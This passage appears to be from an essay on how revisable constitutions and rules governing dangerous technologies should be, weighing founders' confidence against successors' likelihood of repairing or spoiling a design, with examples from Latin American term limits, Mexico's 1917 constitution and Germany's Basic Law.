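Founders who are 70% sure of their design should allow revision if their successors are more than about 2.3 times as likely to repair a bad version as to spoil a good one. If they are 90% sure, the ratio has to be above 9. Overconfident founders will therefore make their institutions too hard to revise. For a dangerous technology, long-run averages can also be misleading, since a few bad decades might be enough for a catastrophe.

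A flexible constitution can survive while losing its limits on presidents. Elkins and colleagues point out that since the early 1990s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have had their constitutions amended so that they could run again. By contrast, no Mexican president has served two terms under the constitution of 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to unusually wide public respect for the document.

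A constitution can protect the means of correcting mistakes and leave most other things open to change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but parliament has changed other parts of it more than sixty times. This approach is closer to Jefferson's view than to Adams's, and it seems the better default when founders know little about the technologies their successors will face. Successors can usually make a flexible rule stricter, but those who benefit from a rule like the veto can block its removal.

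The best amount of flexibility also depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. A limit on pathogen stockpiles should be easy to tighten and hard to loosen, because a temporary majority could do permanent damage by lifting it. Emergency powers to monitor citizens should instead lapse unless a legislature renews them.
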